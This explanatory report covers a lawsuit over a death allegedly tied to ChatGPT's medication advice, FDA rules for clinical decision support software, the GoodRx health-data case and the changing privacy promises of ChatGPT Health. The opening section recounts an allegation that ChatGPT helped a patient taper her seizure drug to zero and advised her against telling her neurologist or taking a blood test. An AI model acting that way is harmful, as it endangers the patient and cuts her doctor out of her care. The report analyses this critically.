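A refusal can also cause harm if the person is determined to stop. Without help tapering, they may stop taking the pills all at once, which for a seizure drug is usually more dangerous than reducing the dose gradually.

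A narrower fixed rule seems better than either a ban on dosing advice or the present default. The model could explain how doctors taper a drug and what can go wrong, but would never encourage a patient to hide a medication change from the prescriber. This rule would withhold very little useful information. It would also work without verification. If the model instead gave tapering schedules only to users with a doctor's approval, a user could get around the rule by claiming to have it.

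### Where a safeguard could have acted

Another general disclaimer would probably have achieved little when Wan first asked about a lower dose, since ChatGPT sometimes told her to see a doctor and she carried on anyway. A referral that addressed her problem had a better chance of working. ChatGPT could have explained that her neurologist might be able to reduce the word-finding trouble, warned her not to change the dose before they spoke, and drafted a message to the clinic about the interviews.

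ChatGPT should have refused when asked for a schedule that ended at zero, and explained that stopping the drug could bring on more seizures and that some seizures kill. Wan might have tried again in a new conversation or with another chatbot, but she was frightened enough to keep raising her doubts, which suggests that a firm answer could have changed her mind.

The easiest opportunity to catch the problem was her January 29 appointment, because a blood test would have revealed it without her having to explain anything. ChatGPT needed only to tell her to mention the change and take the test, but if the complaint is right, it advised her against both.

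The silent phone call changed the appropriate advice from a referral at some convenient time to medical help the same day, because she had epilepsy, was cutting down a seizure drug and may have just had a seizure. A person in that situation needs an ambulance if a seizure lasts more than five minutes or another follows before they recover. The model could have recognised the need for same-day help from one message if its context also included her diagnosis and the taper.

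Software that looked for patterns across many messages could have caught what ChatGPT missed in individual answers. This separate software might keep a short record for each user of whether their dose was falling, whether they had new symptoms and whether a doctor knew. If all three were worrying, it could stop the conversation about doses and show an urgent message, ideally with a way to reach a person. OpenAI already had some of the technology this would need. The Winters complaint quotes the company's description of a memory feature, introduced in April 2025, that lets ChatGPT "learn from many conversations" to personalise its answers.

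The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, make a similar claim in an earlier suit. They allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do so for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

But pattern detection has drawbacks. If a system wrongly flagged one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users, it would interrupt 300,000 people every week. Such errors could occur because many people lower a dose on a doctor's instructions and feel unwell for a while. The software would also have to store each user's medicines and symptoms, which privacy-minded developers try to avoid. A tool that deletes its data after each session could not have detected that Wan's dose had been falling for three weeks.

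### Where the cases stand

The Wan suit had just begun at the end of October 2026. Cara reports that it joins a group of product liability cases over ChatGPT that the San Francisco court first brought together in February. The Nelson and Winters suits, from May and July, are in the same court.

Wan's parents argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The product liability claims concern its design instead. In California, a jury can find a product's design defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and can consider whether a safer design was feasible. The evidence could therefore include whether OpenAI was able to detect a dangerous taper and what drawbacks doing so would have had for other users.

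The plaintiffs want changes to current products as well as money. Nelson's lawyers say OpenAI must pause ChatGPT Health until independent testing shows it is safe. Winters asks for damages and an order compelling reasonable safeguards. Retiring GPT-4o may help OpenAI more against such an order than against a claim for damages, because an order can only change products the company still runs.

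## When the FDA treats drug-information software as a medical device

In the lawsuits over GPT-4o, plaintiffs ask a court to judge ChatGPT after someone has been hurt. Medical device law can apply earlier, because the maker of a device may need the FDA's permission before selling it. Whether a drug-safety tool is a device depends mostly on the purpose its maker offers it for and who will read its output.

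Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is broadly a product, other than a drug, that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating, preventing, curing or mitigating disease. Software alone can be a device. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Before a middle-class device is sold, the FDA usually compares it with one already on the market, and it requires much more evidence for the highest class. A company that wants to avoid this review must limit the uses it offers its tool for. It can sell a language model for drafting letters without asking the FDA, but offering the same model for setting warfarin doses would make it a device.

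In 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act. The act excludes some clinical decision support software, which gives information or recommendations to inform a decision about a patient's care.

### The four criteria

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets this exclusion. The FDA issued the guidance on January 6 and replaced it on January 29 with a version that made a minor correction. It isn't legally binding, but developers use it to predict which products the agency will pursue. To escape device regulation, software must meet all four of these criteria:

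1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a healthcare professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
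4. The maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the software when deciding on an individual patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The FDA judges each function separately, so one app can contain both exempt functions and device functions. The Department of Health and Human Services can bring an exempt function back under device law only if it finds, after a comment period, that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

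### The warfarin warning for a doctor and for a patient

Suppose a doctor prescribing trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole sees an alert about its interaction with warfarin, with a link to the drug label. An app could show the patient the same alert and link. A chatbot might go further and tell the patient to skip tonight's warfarin. The table assumes that each maker offers its tool for the use described here.

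| Criterion | Alert to the doctor | Same alert to the patient | Chatbot says to skip a dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| 2. Medical information | Meets it | Meets it | Doubtful without a reliable source |
| 3. Supports a professional's decision | Meets it | Fails | Fails |
| 4. A professional can check the basis | Meets it if the alert shows its basis | Fails | Fails |
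| Result | Not a device | Device | Device |

The doctor's alert is clearly exempt, because the FDA's examples of exempt software include interaction warnings based on current drug labels or peer-reviewed sources. Pharmacists and nurses count as healthcare professionals too. The alert would stay exempt if it also used the patient's latest blood test result, since the FDA treats a single laboratory result as medical information. Software that analyzes readings from a continuous glucose monitor fails criterion 1, because the FDA counts those readings as a pattern. The agency acknowledges a continuum between a single result and a pattern, but a few warfarin tests taken weeks apart are probably on the exempt side.

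The FDA recommends that such software meet criterion 4 by showing its source prominently, linking to an up-to-date version, and indicating when expected information is missing. For example, a good alert would show that the patient's record contains no recent blood test for warfarin. Patients would benefit from this as much as doctors, but the FDA recommends it only for software that professionals use.

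The patient's alert has the same wording and link, but it fails criterion 3 because its reader is a patient. The FDA says software functions that offer recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". Better sources wouldn't change this, because criterion 4 also requires a healthcare professional. The distinction makes some sense, since a doctor can weigh an alert against the patient's history, while many patients would have to take it on trust. But it is awkward for a simple interaction checker, which a patient may be using because no doctor has looked at both prescriptions together.

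The maker of a device doesn't always need the FDA's permission to sell it. For some low-risk software, the agency uses "enforcement discretion", meaning it chooses not to enforce the device requirements. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA's existing policies on mobile apps and wellness products still apply to patients' software. The maker of the patient's alert would need to find a policy that covers the alert, or ask the agency.

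Another reason the chatbot fails criterion 3 is that telling someone to skip a dose is a treatment instruction. A clinic may give that instruction when a blood test shows that warfarin is having too strong an effect, but the chatbot may not have the test result. The FDA's closest example is software that calculates how much insulin a diabetic patient should take with a meal. The agency treats it as a device because the user is a patient and the decision is urgent.

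### What changed from 2022

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options counted as a medical device. According to the law firm Covington, developers therefore seemed to have to offer a list even when only one option made medical sense. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria for non-device software.

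One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Such software could have suggested trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to the doctor at the walk-in clinic. The inputs in that example don't include the patient's other medicines, so software that used only those inputs would miss the warfarin.

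Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of this change. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, software that gives a single recommendation can now fall outside the definition of a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, argue that such software still fails criterion 3 but that the FDA has chosen not to regulate it. The FDA's wording supports the second reading, which gives developers less security because the agency could later decide to regulate the software. The FDA also hasn't explained how a developer should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate.

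The agency has softened its position on risk scores in the same way. In 2022, it treated software that calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease as a device. It now tolerates some of these scores, such as one that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA was sometimes too strict with low-risk software. But they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a score that nobody has properly validated could mislead a doctor.

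The FDA still regulates software for urgent decisions as a device, but its main reason has changed. In 2022, it relied on criterion 3. It now relies mainly on criterion 4, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation. The January 29 correction removed leftover references to urgency from the discussion of criterion 3, although several examples still cite both criteria.

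According to the FDA, software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug with a narrow safety margin, is exempt. Software is a device if it uses symptoms and the level of digoxin in the blood to assess whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and then recommends the antidote. By the same reasoning, software that warns the doctor before a patient on warfarin takes the first antibiotic tablet is exempt, but software that responds to black stools by recommending a drug to reverse the warfarin would be a device.

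Cases between those two points are less clear. The FDA treats a prediction of a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours as urgent, but it sets no general time limit. Warfarin's effect builds over several days after a patient starts the antibiotic, so the FDA might or might not treat a prediction of bleeding later that week as urgent.

The FDA's underlying concern is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which it says increases when people must act quickly. Cooley criticises the agency for supporting this with only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. The citation is weak, but in more recent experiments, wrong suggestions from AI also led pharmacists and radiologists into errors.

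### What the FDA has left open

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced the January changes as a way to promote innovation in AI. Yet the guidance mentions AI only in a list of methods that a developer might describe to doctors. It doesn't explain how a language model could meet criterion 4.

That criterion may be hard for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind their software and the results of validation studies. In one example, the developer of a tool that recommends follow-up after a mammogram discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten hospitals or clinics. The FDA still considers the tool a device, partly because doctors can't tell whether the cases resemble their own patients or which factors led to a recommendation.

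The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that training datasets are often so large that developers can't know everything they contain. A developer that builds on another company's language model may know even less. A tool that retrieves the warfarin label and shows the doctor the relevant passage has a better case for exemption, because the doctor can check the advice without understanding the model. The FDA hasn't confirmed that this would be enough.

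The larger omission is software for patients. The drafts of the 2022 guidance included enforcement discretion for some consumer software, but the FDA left this out of the final version and did not restore it in 2026. According to Covington, the agency planned to revise its policy on mobile medical apps during the 2026 fiscal year, which could have clarified the regulatory status of symptom checkers and similar tools. The fiscal year ended on September 30, and the FDA does not appear to have published a revised policy by early December.

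The FDA (2026) issued final guidance on October 20 about apps that drug companies offer with their own prescription medicines. It covers when a company must submit an app's content to the agency and when the drug's label should mention the app, according to Reuters' *US FDA issues guidance on apps used with prescription drugs* (2026). It does not apply to independent chatbots that answer questions about the same medicines.

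The FDA's most relevant step on chatbots in 2026 was a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on August 18. The FDA states that the paper is not draft or final guidance and doesn't change its policy. The paper proposes judging the risk of each AI function on two scales: how far the function directs or takes action, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low on both, while advice on changing an insulin dose would rank much higher, even though the software only provides information.

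Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering whether tools for patients carry greater risk, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. The agency also asks about conversations that move gradually from general information to more directive advice. Both concerns closely fit the Wan case, in which ChatGPT's advice escalated in much this way.

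*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, describes how the FDA might test for these problems. The proposed tests include long conversations, attempts to manipulate the model emotionally, and questions about drug interactions. A device could fail by sending too many people to emergency departments or too few. If such tests had been required for ChatGPT, they might have exposed the weakness that the single-question studies missed.

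Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which AI functions are devices. Formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later. The agency also has more than 500 comments to review, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

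The FDA has little experience of authorising this kind of product. In September, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared an UpDoc product with a language-model function in December 2025. Both may be right, because Innolitics describes the product as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol, which the FDA may not count as a generative AI device.

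### What "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" achieves

Commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's authority, according to MedTech Dive, even though the agency views software that advises patients as a device. This is because a chatbot is a device only if the company offers it for a medical purpose. If it doesn't, the four criteria don't matter. Companies therefore have good reason to state that a product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", as OpenAI does for ChatGPT Health.

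A federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use by the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertisements and company statements, but also from the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A disclaimer is only part of this evidence, and it probably carries the most weight when the other evidence is consistent with it, as with a general chatbot that its maker promotes for writing and programming.

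A company's other claims can outweigh its disclaimer. If an app's terms of use say it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but the company advertises in the app store that it will "tell you which medicines to stop", the FDA could reasonably treat the advertising as better evidence of the app's intended use. An app's design can also contradict its disclaimer. If an app asks for a patient's warfarin dose and latest blood test result, then displays a new dose, its only obvious purpose is treatment.

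The FDA took the design argument further in a 2025 warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a wearable band that estimates blood pressure. WHOOP presented the estimates as a wellness feature, but the FDA argued that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Gonzalez and Newberger considered this argument weak, and the FDA largely abandoned it in its revised wellness guidance in January 2026. Companies may now offer such estimates for wellness if they meet several conditions, including that the product has no "claims, functionality, or outputs" that prompt or guide specific clinical action.

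The new policy is more lenient, but it still depends on what a product does. The FDA wrote that condition for products with sensors. If it applied the same condition to a chatbot, an instruction to skip a dose of warfarin would fail, regardless of the disclaimer.

Adding a referral to the answer might not help either. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper takes the view that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive. For example, a patient who follows the instruction "Skip tonight's warfarin and talk to your doctor in the morning" will miss the dose before talking to the doctor.

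Some advocates would go further and regulate chatbots based on how people use them. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. The best argument for this is that patients face the same danger either way. OpenAI also publishes how many people ask ChatGPT health questions, so it can't claim to be unaware of this use.

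The regulation on intended use already gives this argument some support, because a company's knowledge that people use its product for an unadvertised purpose can be evidence of intent. The regulation makes an exception when healthcare providers use lawfully marketed devices in unapproved ways, but this wouldn't apply to patients using a chatbot. Still, knowledge is only one factor, and the FDA would have to persuade a court that it showed intent.

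The main objection is that actual use is too broad a test. Some patients record their doses in a spreadsheet, and many look up symptoms with a search engine, but few people would want the FDA to approve either product. Companies also update chatbots often, and a review before each release could delay safer versions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two risk scales but opposes using the word "device" for tools outside the statutory definition. The FDA also noted in 2024 that a generative model can do so many things that the limits of its intended use may be hard to confirm, which makes it difficult to assign the product to a risk class.

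A better test would consider both the product's design and what is known about how people use it. A general chatbot that answers a question about warfarin would stay outside device law, but a feature that imports a patient's medication list and gives advice about those drugs would be a device, even if its terms of use disclaimed any medical purpose. The FDA could still use enforcement discretion for simple interaction warnings and concentrate on features that recommend starting or stopping a drug or changing its dose.

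This would also reduce developers' current incentive to be vague about what their products are for. A company that builds a careful interaction checker for patients and advertises it honestly has made a medical device, while another company's general chatbot may answer the same question less reliably and escape regulation because of a disclaimer. Other developers avoid the problem by building administrative tools instead. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive.

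A company that avoids device regulation can still face suits like the one brought by Wan's parents, and may even be more exposed to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk device blocks many claims under state law. But a chatbot might well go through a lighter review, which generally gives its maker much less protection.

### The European rule

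European law is stricter about software for doctors. In 2017, in a case brought by the French trade association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on software that uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. It held that such software is a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, even though it doesn't act on the body. The doctor's warfarin alert, which is exempt in the United States, would therefore probably be a device in Europe if it used the patient's record. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, so an outside body must normally assess the manufacturer before the software is sold. The software is in class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. The rule doesn't exempt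 software used by professionals, so the doctor's alert and the patient's alert are subject to the same rule. But intended purpose in Europe also depends on the manufacturer's labels, instructions and promotional material, so a general chatbot with a consistent disclaimer could escape device regulation there too.

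## GoodRx: medication names sent to advertisers

In February 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused GoodRx, which offers prescription coupons and online doctor's visits, of sending the names of users' medicines to Facebook, Google and other companies after promising not to. More than 55 million people had visited its website or used its apps since January 2017. GoodRx settled without admitting the allegations, so no court ruled on them. But the government's complaint quotes GoodRx's emails and public apology, which support the claim that it sent medicine names to Facebook.

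### From a drug page to a Facebook profile

To find a coupon, a GoodRx user enters a drug, a dose, a quantity and a location. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed on the FTC's behalf, describes what else happened on the page:

1. The user's browser loaded a tracking pixel, a short piece of Facebook's code that GoodRx had added to its website. In an app, a software development kit (SDK), a package of another company's code, can do the same job.
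2. The pixel recorded an "event". Standard events cover routine actions such as opening a page, but GoodRx also created its own, with names such as "Drug Name" and "Drug Category". Their contents could be "Lipitor" and "high cholesterol".
3. The pixel sent the event to Facebook with the page's web address, which often included the drug's name as well.
4. Identifiers went with it. At first these included the user's network address and postcode, and from May 2019 also the user's name, email address and phone number. Google's SDKs sent the phone's coordinates and its advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps.
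5. Facebook could then match the identifiers to an account.

Websites often convert an email address into a fixed string of characters, called a hash, before sending it to a platform. A stranger can't easily read the address from the hash, but the platform can hash its own members' addresses in the same way and look for matches. Hashing therefore does little to hide a patient from a platform that already has their email address.

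GoodRx also sent data without the pixel. The companies that process coupon purchases gave GoodRx a record of each prescription filled. In August 2019, according to the complaint, GoodRx used these records to make a list of buyers for each of four drugs, then uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers or advertising IDs to Facebook. It gave the lists names such as "atorvastatin claims" and showed the buyers ads featuring the drug they had bought. Other campaigns targeted people who had looked at pages about HIV, hepatitis C or pregnancy.

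Facebook's rules prohibited advertisers from sending it health information, but GoodRx's marketing staff could create tracking events without formal review. After Consumer Reports reported the sharing in February 2020, GoodRx's chief technology officer wrote in an internal email, "What we do not have is the data we are sharing by partner."

### What the warfarin lookup would reveal

Suppose the patient on warfarin looks up both medicines on a coupon site set up the way GoodRx's allegedly was. The values in this table are invented.

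| What the site sends | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Drug name | Warfarin | A risk of blood clots, often from an irregular heartbeat |
| Drug category | "Blood clots" | The same, with no need for medical knowledge |
| Dose and quantity | 5 mg, 90 tablets | Long-term treatment |
| Second drug, same day | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | A current infection |
| Pharmacy and postcode | A shop near home | Where the patient lives |
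| Email address | The patient's own | Who the patient is |

The platform would have the names of two drugs that are dangerous together, and its software would use them to choose advertisements.

Advertisers could also draw the wrong conclusions about a user's health. A daughter who looks up warfarin for her father might end up on a list of people with heart trouble. The complaint argues that such disclosures could cause embarrassment or affect someone's job, housing or insurance, but it doesn't describe anyone this happened to.

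### The promises and the charges

From at least October 2017, GoodRx's privacy policy said the company would "never provide advertisers or any other third parties" with information revealing a health condition. GoodRx dropped "or any other third parties" in about March 2019 and removed the whole sentence a month later, without telling users. According to the complaint, its telehealth site, HeyDoctor, displayed a seal reading "HIPAA Secure. Patient Data Protected." for several months that year, although HIPAA did not apply to the company.

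Five of the complaint's eight counts allege that GoodRx made false statements about sharing data, limiting what recipients did with it, and complying with HIPAA and an advertising industry code. Two allege that it engaged in unfair practices by having inadequate safeguards and by using health information for advertising without consent. The last alleges that GoodRx broke the Health Breach Notification Rule by not telling users what had happened.

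The five deception counts would have been much harder to bring if GoodRx had promised less. The two unfairness counts don't depend on a broken promise, so they are important for other apps.

### A small fine and a strict order

GoodRx paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million, less than 3 cents for each person who had used its site or apps. The penalty was only for the notification charge, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice.

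The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) permanently bans GoodRx from disclosing health information to third parties for advertising, even with the user's consent. The order is stricter than earlier FTC settlements, which let companies keep sharing data if they explained it clearly and got permission, according to The Markup's *The FTC Is Taking On Telehealth’s Data Sharing Problem, Starting With GoodRx* (2023).

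GoodRx needs users' consent for most other disclosures to third parties, and accepting its terms of use doesn't count as consent. It must name the recipients and explain how each may use the data. Disclosures made to measure whether advertisements work fall under this consent rule, not the ban, so advertising companies could still receive some health information.

The order doesn't treat a contractor as a third party if the contractor uses the data only to serve GoodRx and improve that service. If GoodRx added a chatbot, it could probably send users' questions to an outside model provider on those terms without asking users for separate consent.

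GoodRx also had to publish a schedule for deleting each type of data, check its pixels and SDKs, and hire independent assessors every two years. It had 60 days to tell the companies that received health information to delete it, and to demand written confirmation. But the order doesn't bind Facebook or Google, and GoodRx could resume advertising through them once they confirmed receiving the instruction, whether or not they had deleted anything. Deletion also might not undo what Facebook had already learned, since the complaint alleges that Facebook used the data for its own research and to improve its advertising.

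### GoodRx's response and the users' lawsuits

GoodRx (2023) called the matter "an old issue" that it had dealt with almost three years earlier. It said that many hospitals and government websites used the same pixel, and that the FTC was applying the notification rule in a new way. The last point has some force, because the FTC had never enforced the rule before and published its warning to health apps in September 2021, after most of the alleged sharing had ended.

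GoodRx's claim that "no medical records were shared" is less convincing. The company said the pixel had mainly sent network addresses and web addresses, but a web address containing "lipitor" can reveal a person's treatment without any medical record. GoodRx also didn't mention the lists of buyers in the statement. According to the complaint, the problem lasted longer than GoodRx suggested because some browsers had stored the old pixel and kept sending data for several thousand users until November 2020.

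Users have sought far more money than the government did. HIPAA Journal reports that GoodRx agreed to a $25 million settlement with them in December 2024. In July 2025, a federal court let most of the users' claims against Meta, Google and another tracking company proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Google Fail to Shake Much of GoodRx User Privacy Complaint* (2025). Criteo, an advertising company that the FTC says received GoodRx data, told HIPAA Journal that it never received names, email addresses or prescription information.

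In August 2025, a jury in a similar case held the recipient of the data liable. It found that Meta had violated California privacy law by collecting data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app.

### When sharing counts as a breach

The 2009 Health Breach Notification Rule applies to companies outside HIPAA that offer a "personal health record". This is an electronic record of identifiable health information that the company manages mainly for the user and can draw from several sources. The FTC argued that GoodRx offered one because it combined information users typed in with purchase records and prescriptions from its telehealth doctors.

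Under the rule, a breach occurs whenever someone acquires the information without the user's authorisation, so a company can cause one without being hacked, by sending the data to an advertiser. It must then notify the affected users and the FTC, and the news media if the breach affects 500 or more people in one state.

Because GoodRx settled, no court ruled on this interpretation. The FTC wrote it into the rule in an amendment that took effect on July 29, 2024. The amended rule expressly covers health apps and includes unauthorised disclosures in the definition of a breach. A product can be covered if it has the technical capacity to draw on several sources, even if a user connects only one. A company's breach notice must also identify who obtained the data.

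The FTC's commissioners passed the amendment three to two. The dissenters argued that it exceeded what Congress had authorised, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the agency's chairman in January 2025.

The amended rule would probably cover a medication app that stores a drug list and can import pharmacy records, but probably not a chatbot that answers one question and keeps no record. Even for products it covers, the rule requires notice only after a breach, when the advertiser already has the patient's drug list.

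### Washington's consent requirement

Washington State's My Health My Data Act is meant to prevent such disclosures. Most of its requirements took effect in March 2024. It applies to businesses of any size that operate in Washington or target people there, but excludes information that HIPAA protects. Its definition of health data includes medicines a person takes and conditions that software infers from other information, so it would cover the warfarin lookup.

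A business needs consent to collect health data unless the data is necessary to provide what the user asked for. It needs separate consent to share the data for another purpose. To sell the data, it needs a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year. Users can ask which third parties received their data, and can have the data deleted.

Under these rules, the developer of an AI tool could send the warfarin question to a model provider because the patient has asked for an answer, but would need separate permission to send it to an advertising platform. People can sue under the state's consumer protection law, which matters when regulators have few staff, but they must first find out that their data was shared, as GoodRx's users did from Consumer Reports.

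### From coupon pages to chatbots

A pixel works the same way on a page with a chatbot. By default, it may reveal only that someone opened the page. If the developer puts the user's question in the web address or in a custom event, the platform also receives the question, which could disclose much more than a coupon search.

Browser extensions can also send chatbot conversations to other companies, even when the chatbot's developer has installed no tracker. In December 2025, the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy and related extensions, with about 8 million users, were copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. According to its privacy policy, Urban VPN Proxy shared AI prompts with an affiliated data broker, a company that trades in personal data. The extensions read conversations inside the browser, so encryption in transit and the chatbot developer's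 privacy promises did not protect them.

A company that runs both a chatbot and an advertising business can use chatbot conversations to target advertisements without a tracking pixel. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements in most countries. Meta says it doesn't use health topics for this, so patients depend on its software to detect health questions.

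Regulators have brought several more health-data cases since GoodRx. In 2023, the FTC used the notification rule against the fertility app Premom and reached a $7.8 million settlement with the online therapy company BetterHelp. In July 2025, the website Healthline agreed to pay California $1.55 million over claims that it had shared the titles of articles people read, some of which suggested a diagnosis. An article title can reveal as much as a drug name in a web address, though none of these cases concerned chatbot conversations.

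Scaturro and Zenda reported in *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (October 2026) that the FTC had barred a data company from selling information about people's visits to hospitals, dialysis clinics and abortion clinics, but that little stops other companies from selling such information.

### Bills in Congress

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026*, would ban data brokers from selling or sharing health data and ban anyone else from supplying it to them. Its definition of health data includes health inquiries made through "prompts or other information entered into an artificial intelligence system". It exempts disclosures that HIPAA permits and those the person has validly authorised. The FTC, state attorneys general and individuals could sue, and penalties could reach 15% of the parent company's annual revenue.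 For a company with GoodRx's 2022 revenue of about $767 million, the maximum would be about $115 million.

The bill would apply most clearly to a broker that bought chatbot conversations from a browser extension. It might not stop a chatbot developer from sending users' questions to Facebook through a pixel. The bill defines a data broker as a company that provides data it didn't collect directly from the people concerned, and it excludes services whose product isn't sensitive personal data or access to it. An advertising platform could argue that it sells advertising space, not data. If that argument succeeded, the ban wouldn't apply because the developer wouldn't be supplying a broker.

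The bill also looks unlikely to pass. Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced the House version on June 25, and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the Senate version on July 13. Neither version had a Republican among its original sponsors. The Senate version was still in committee in late August, according to the legislation tracker Modern Action. Both versions will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

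The Health Information Privacy Reform Act (HIPRA) has advanced further. It would extend federal privacy duties to organisations outside HIPAA, and the Senate health committee approved it unanimously, according to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026). Gary Hsuanyu Liu points out in a commentary for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center that the bill would leave HHS and the FTC to write the protections. The health data company Sahha reports in *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* that the committee removed a requirement for health apps to tell users that HIPAA doesn't protect their data. That disclosure would have corrected the false impression that the seal on HeyDoctor's website gave.

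Another bill, the SECURE Data Act, would let people nationwide see, correct and delete their personal data, but would largely override state privacy laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Republicans Schedule Hearing on Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). Depending on the bill's final wording, people in Washington State could lose the right to refuse before an app shares their medication list.

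## ChatGPT Health: how its data promises changed in 2026

The FTC could accuse GoodRx of deception because GoodRx had allegedly broken a written promise. OpenAI instead changed its promise about the health service in ChatGPT, which lets people in the United States connect their medical records and fitness data to the chatbot. In January 2026, OpenAI said it did not train its main models on any conversation in the service. Since November 19, it has reserved the right to train on conversations that refer to a user's medical records, depending on the user's settings.

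### The training promise in January, July and November

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7 in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). It was a separate space inside ChatGPT, open at first to a small group of early users, who could connect medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal. ChatGPT could use an ordinary chat, such as one about a recent house move, to improve a health answer, but ordinary chats could not draw on anything in the health space. OpenAI promised that "Conversations in Health are not used to train our foundation models." Foundation models are the large general models that ChatGPT runs on, so the promise did not clearly cover smaller models, such as those that screen chats for abuse.

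The first help page, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, was less consistent. Most of its answers ruled out training altogether, but the answer about HIPAA added "by default". Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) described the exclusion in the same way. "By default" usually means a setting can change the outcome, but the page mentioned no such setting.

On July 23, OpenAI relaunched the service for American adults as Health in ChatGPT and removed the separate space. ChatGPT could now use connected records in any conversation. The new promise not to train on users' data was narrower than the old one, covering only connected data and the conversations that used it, but it was firmer because it applied "regardless of the model-training setting you choose for ChatGPT". The user's ordinary setting applied to all other health conversations.

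Oddly, this gave the patient on warfarin more protection if they shared more data. OpenAI promised not to train on the conversation if they connected their hospital account and ChatGPT used it in the answer, but it could train on the same question about the antibiotic if they connected no records and hadn't opted out.

OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated November 19, removed that protection. OpenAI still promises not to train foundation models on the synced records, but depending on the user's settings, it may now use "conversations that reference Connected Health Accounts data, and content derived from it". In the current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells people who object to turn off "Improve the model for everyone". The page describes no separate setting for health, so patients who want to exclude their health conversations have to exclude their other conversations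 too.

OpenAI also narrowed its promise on advertising. In July, it said it would not target advertisements using connected data or conversations that used that data. The November promise covers only the synced data. OpenAI hasn't said it will use the conversations for advertising, but it no longer rules this out in the notice or the help page. The change matters mainly to people on the Free and Go plans, since OpenAI was testing advertisements on those plans and not on the more expensive ones, according to Paubox's *OpenAI ad policy update puts healthcare AI governance back in focus*.

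| | January 7 | July 23 | November 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use connected records | Only in the health space | Any chat | Any chat |
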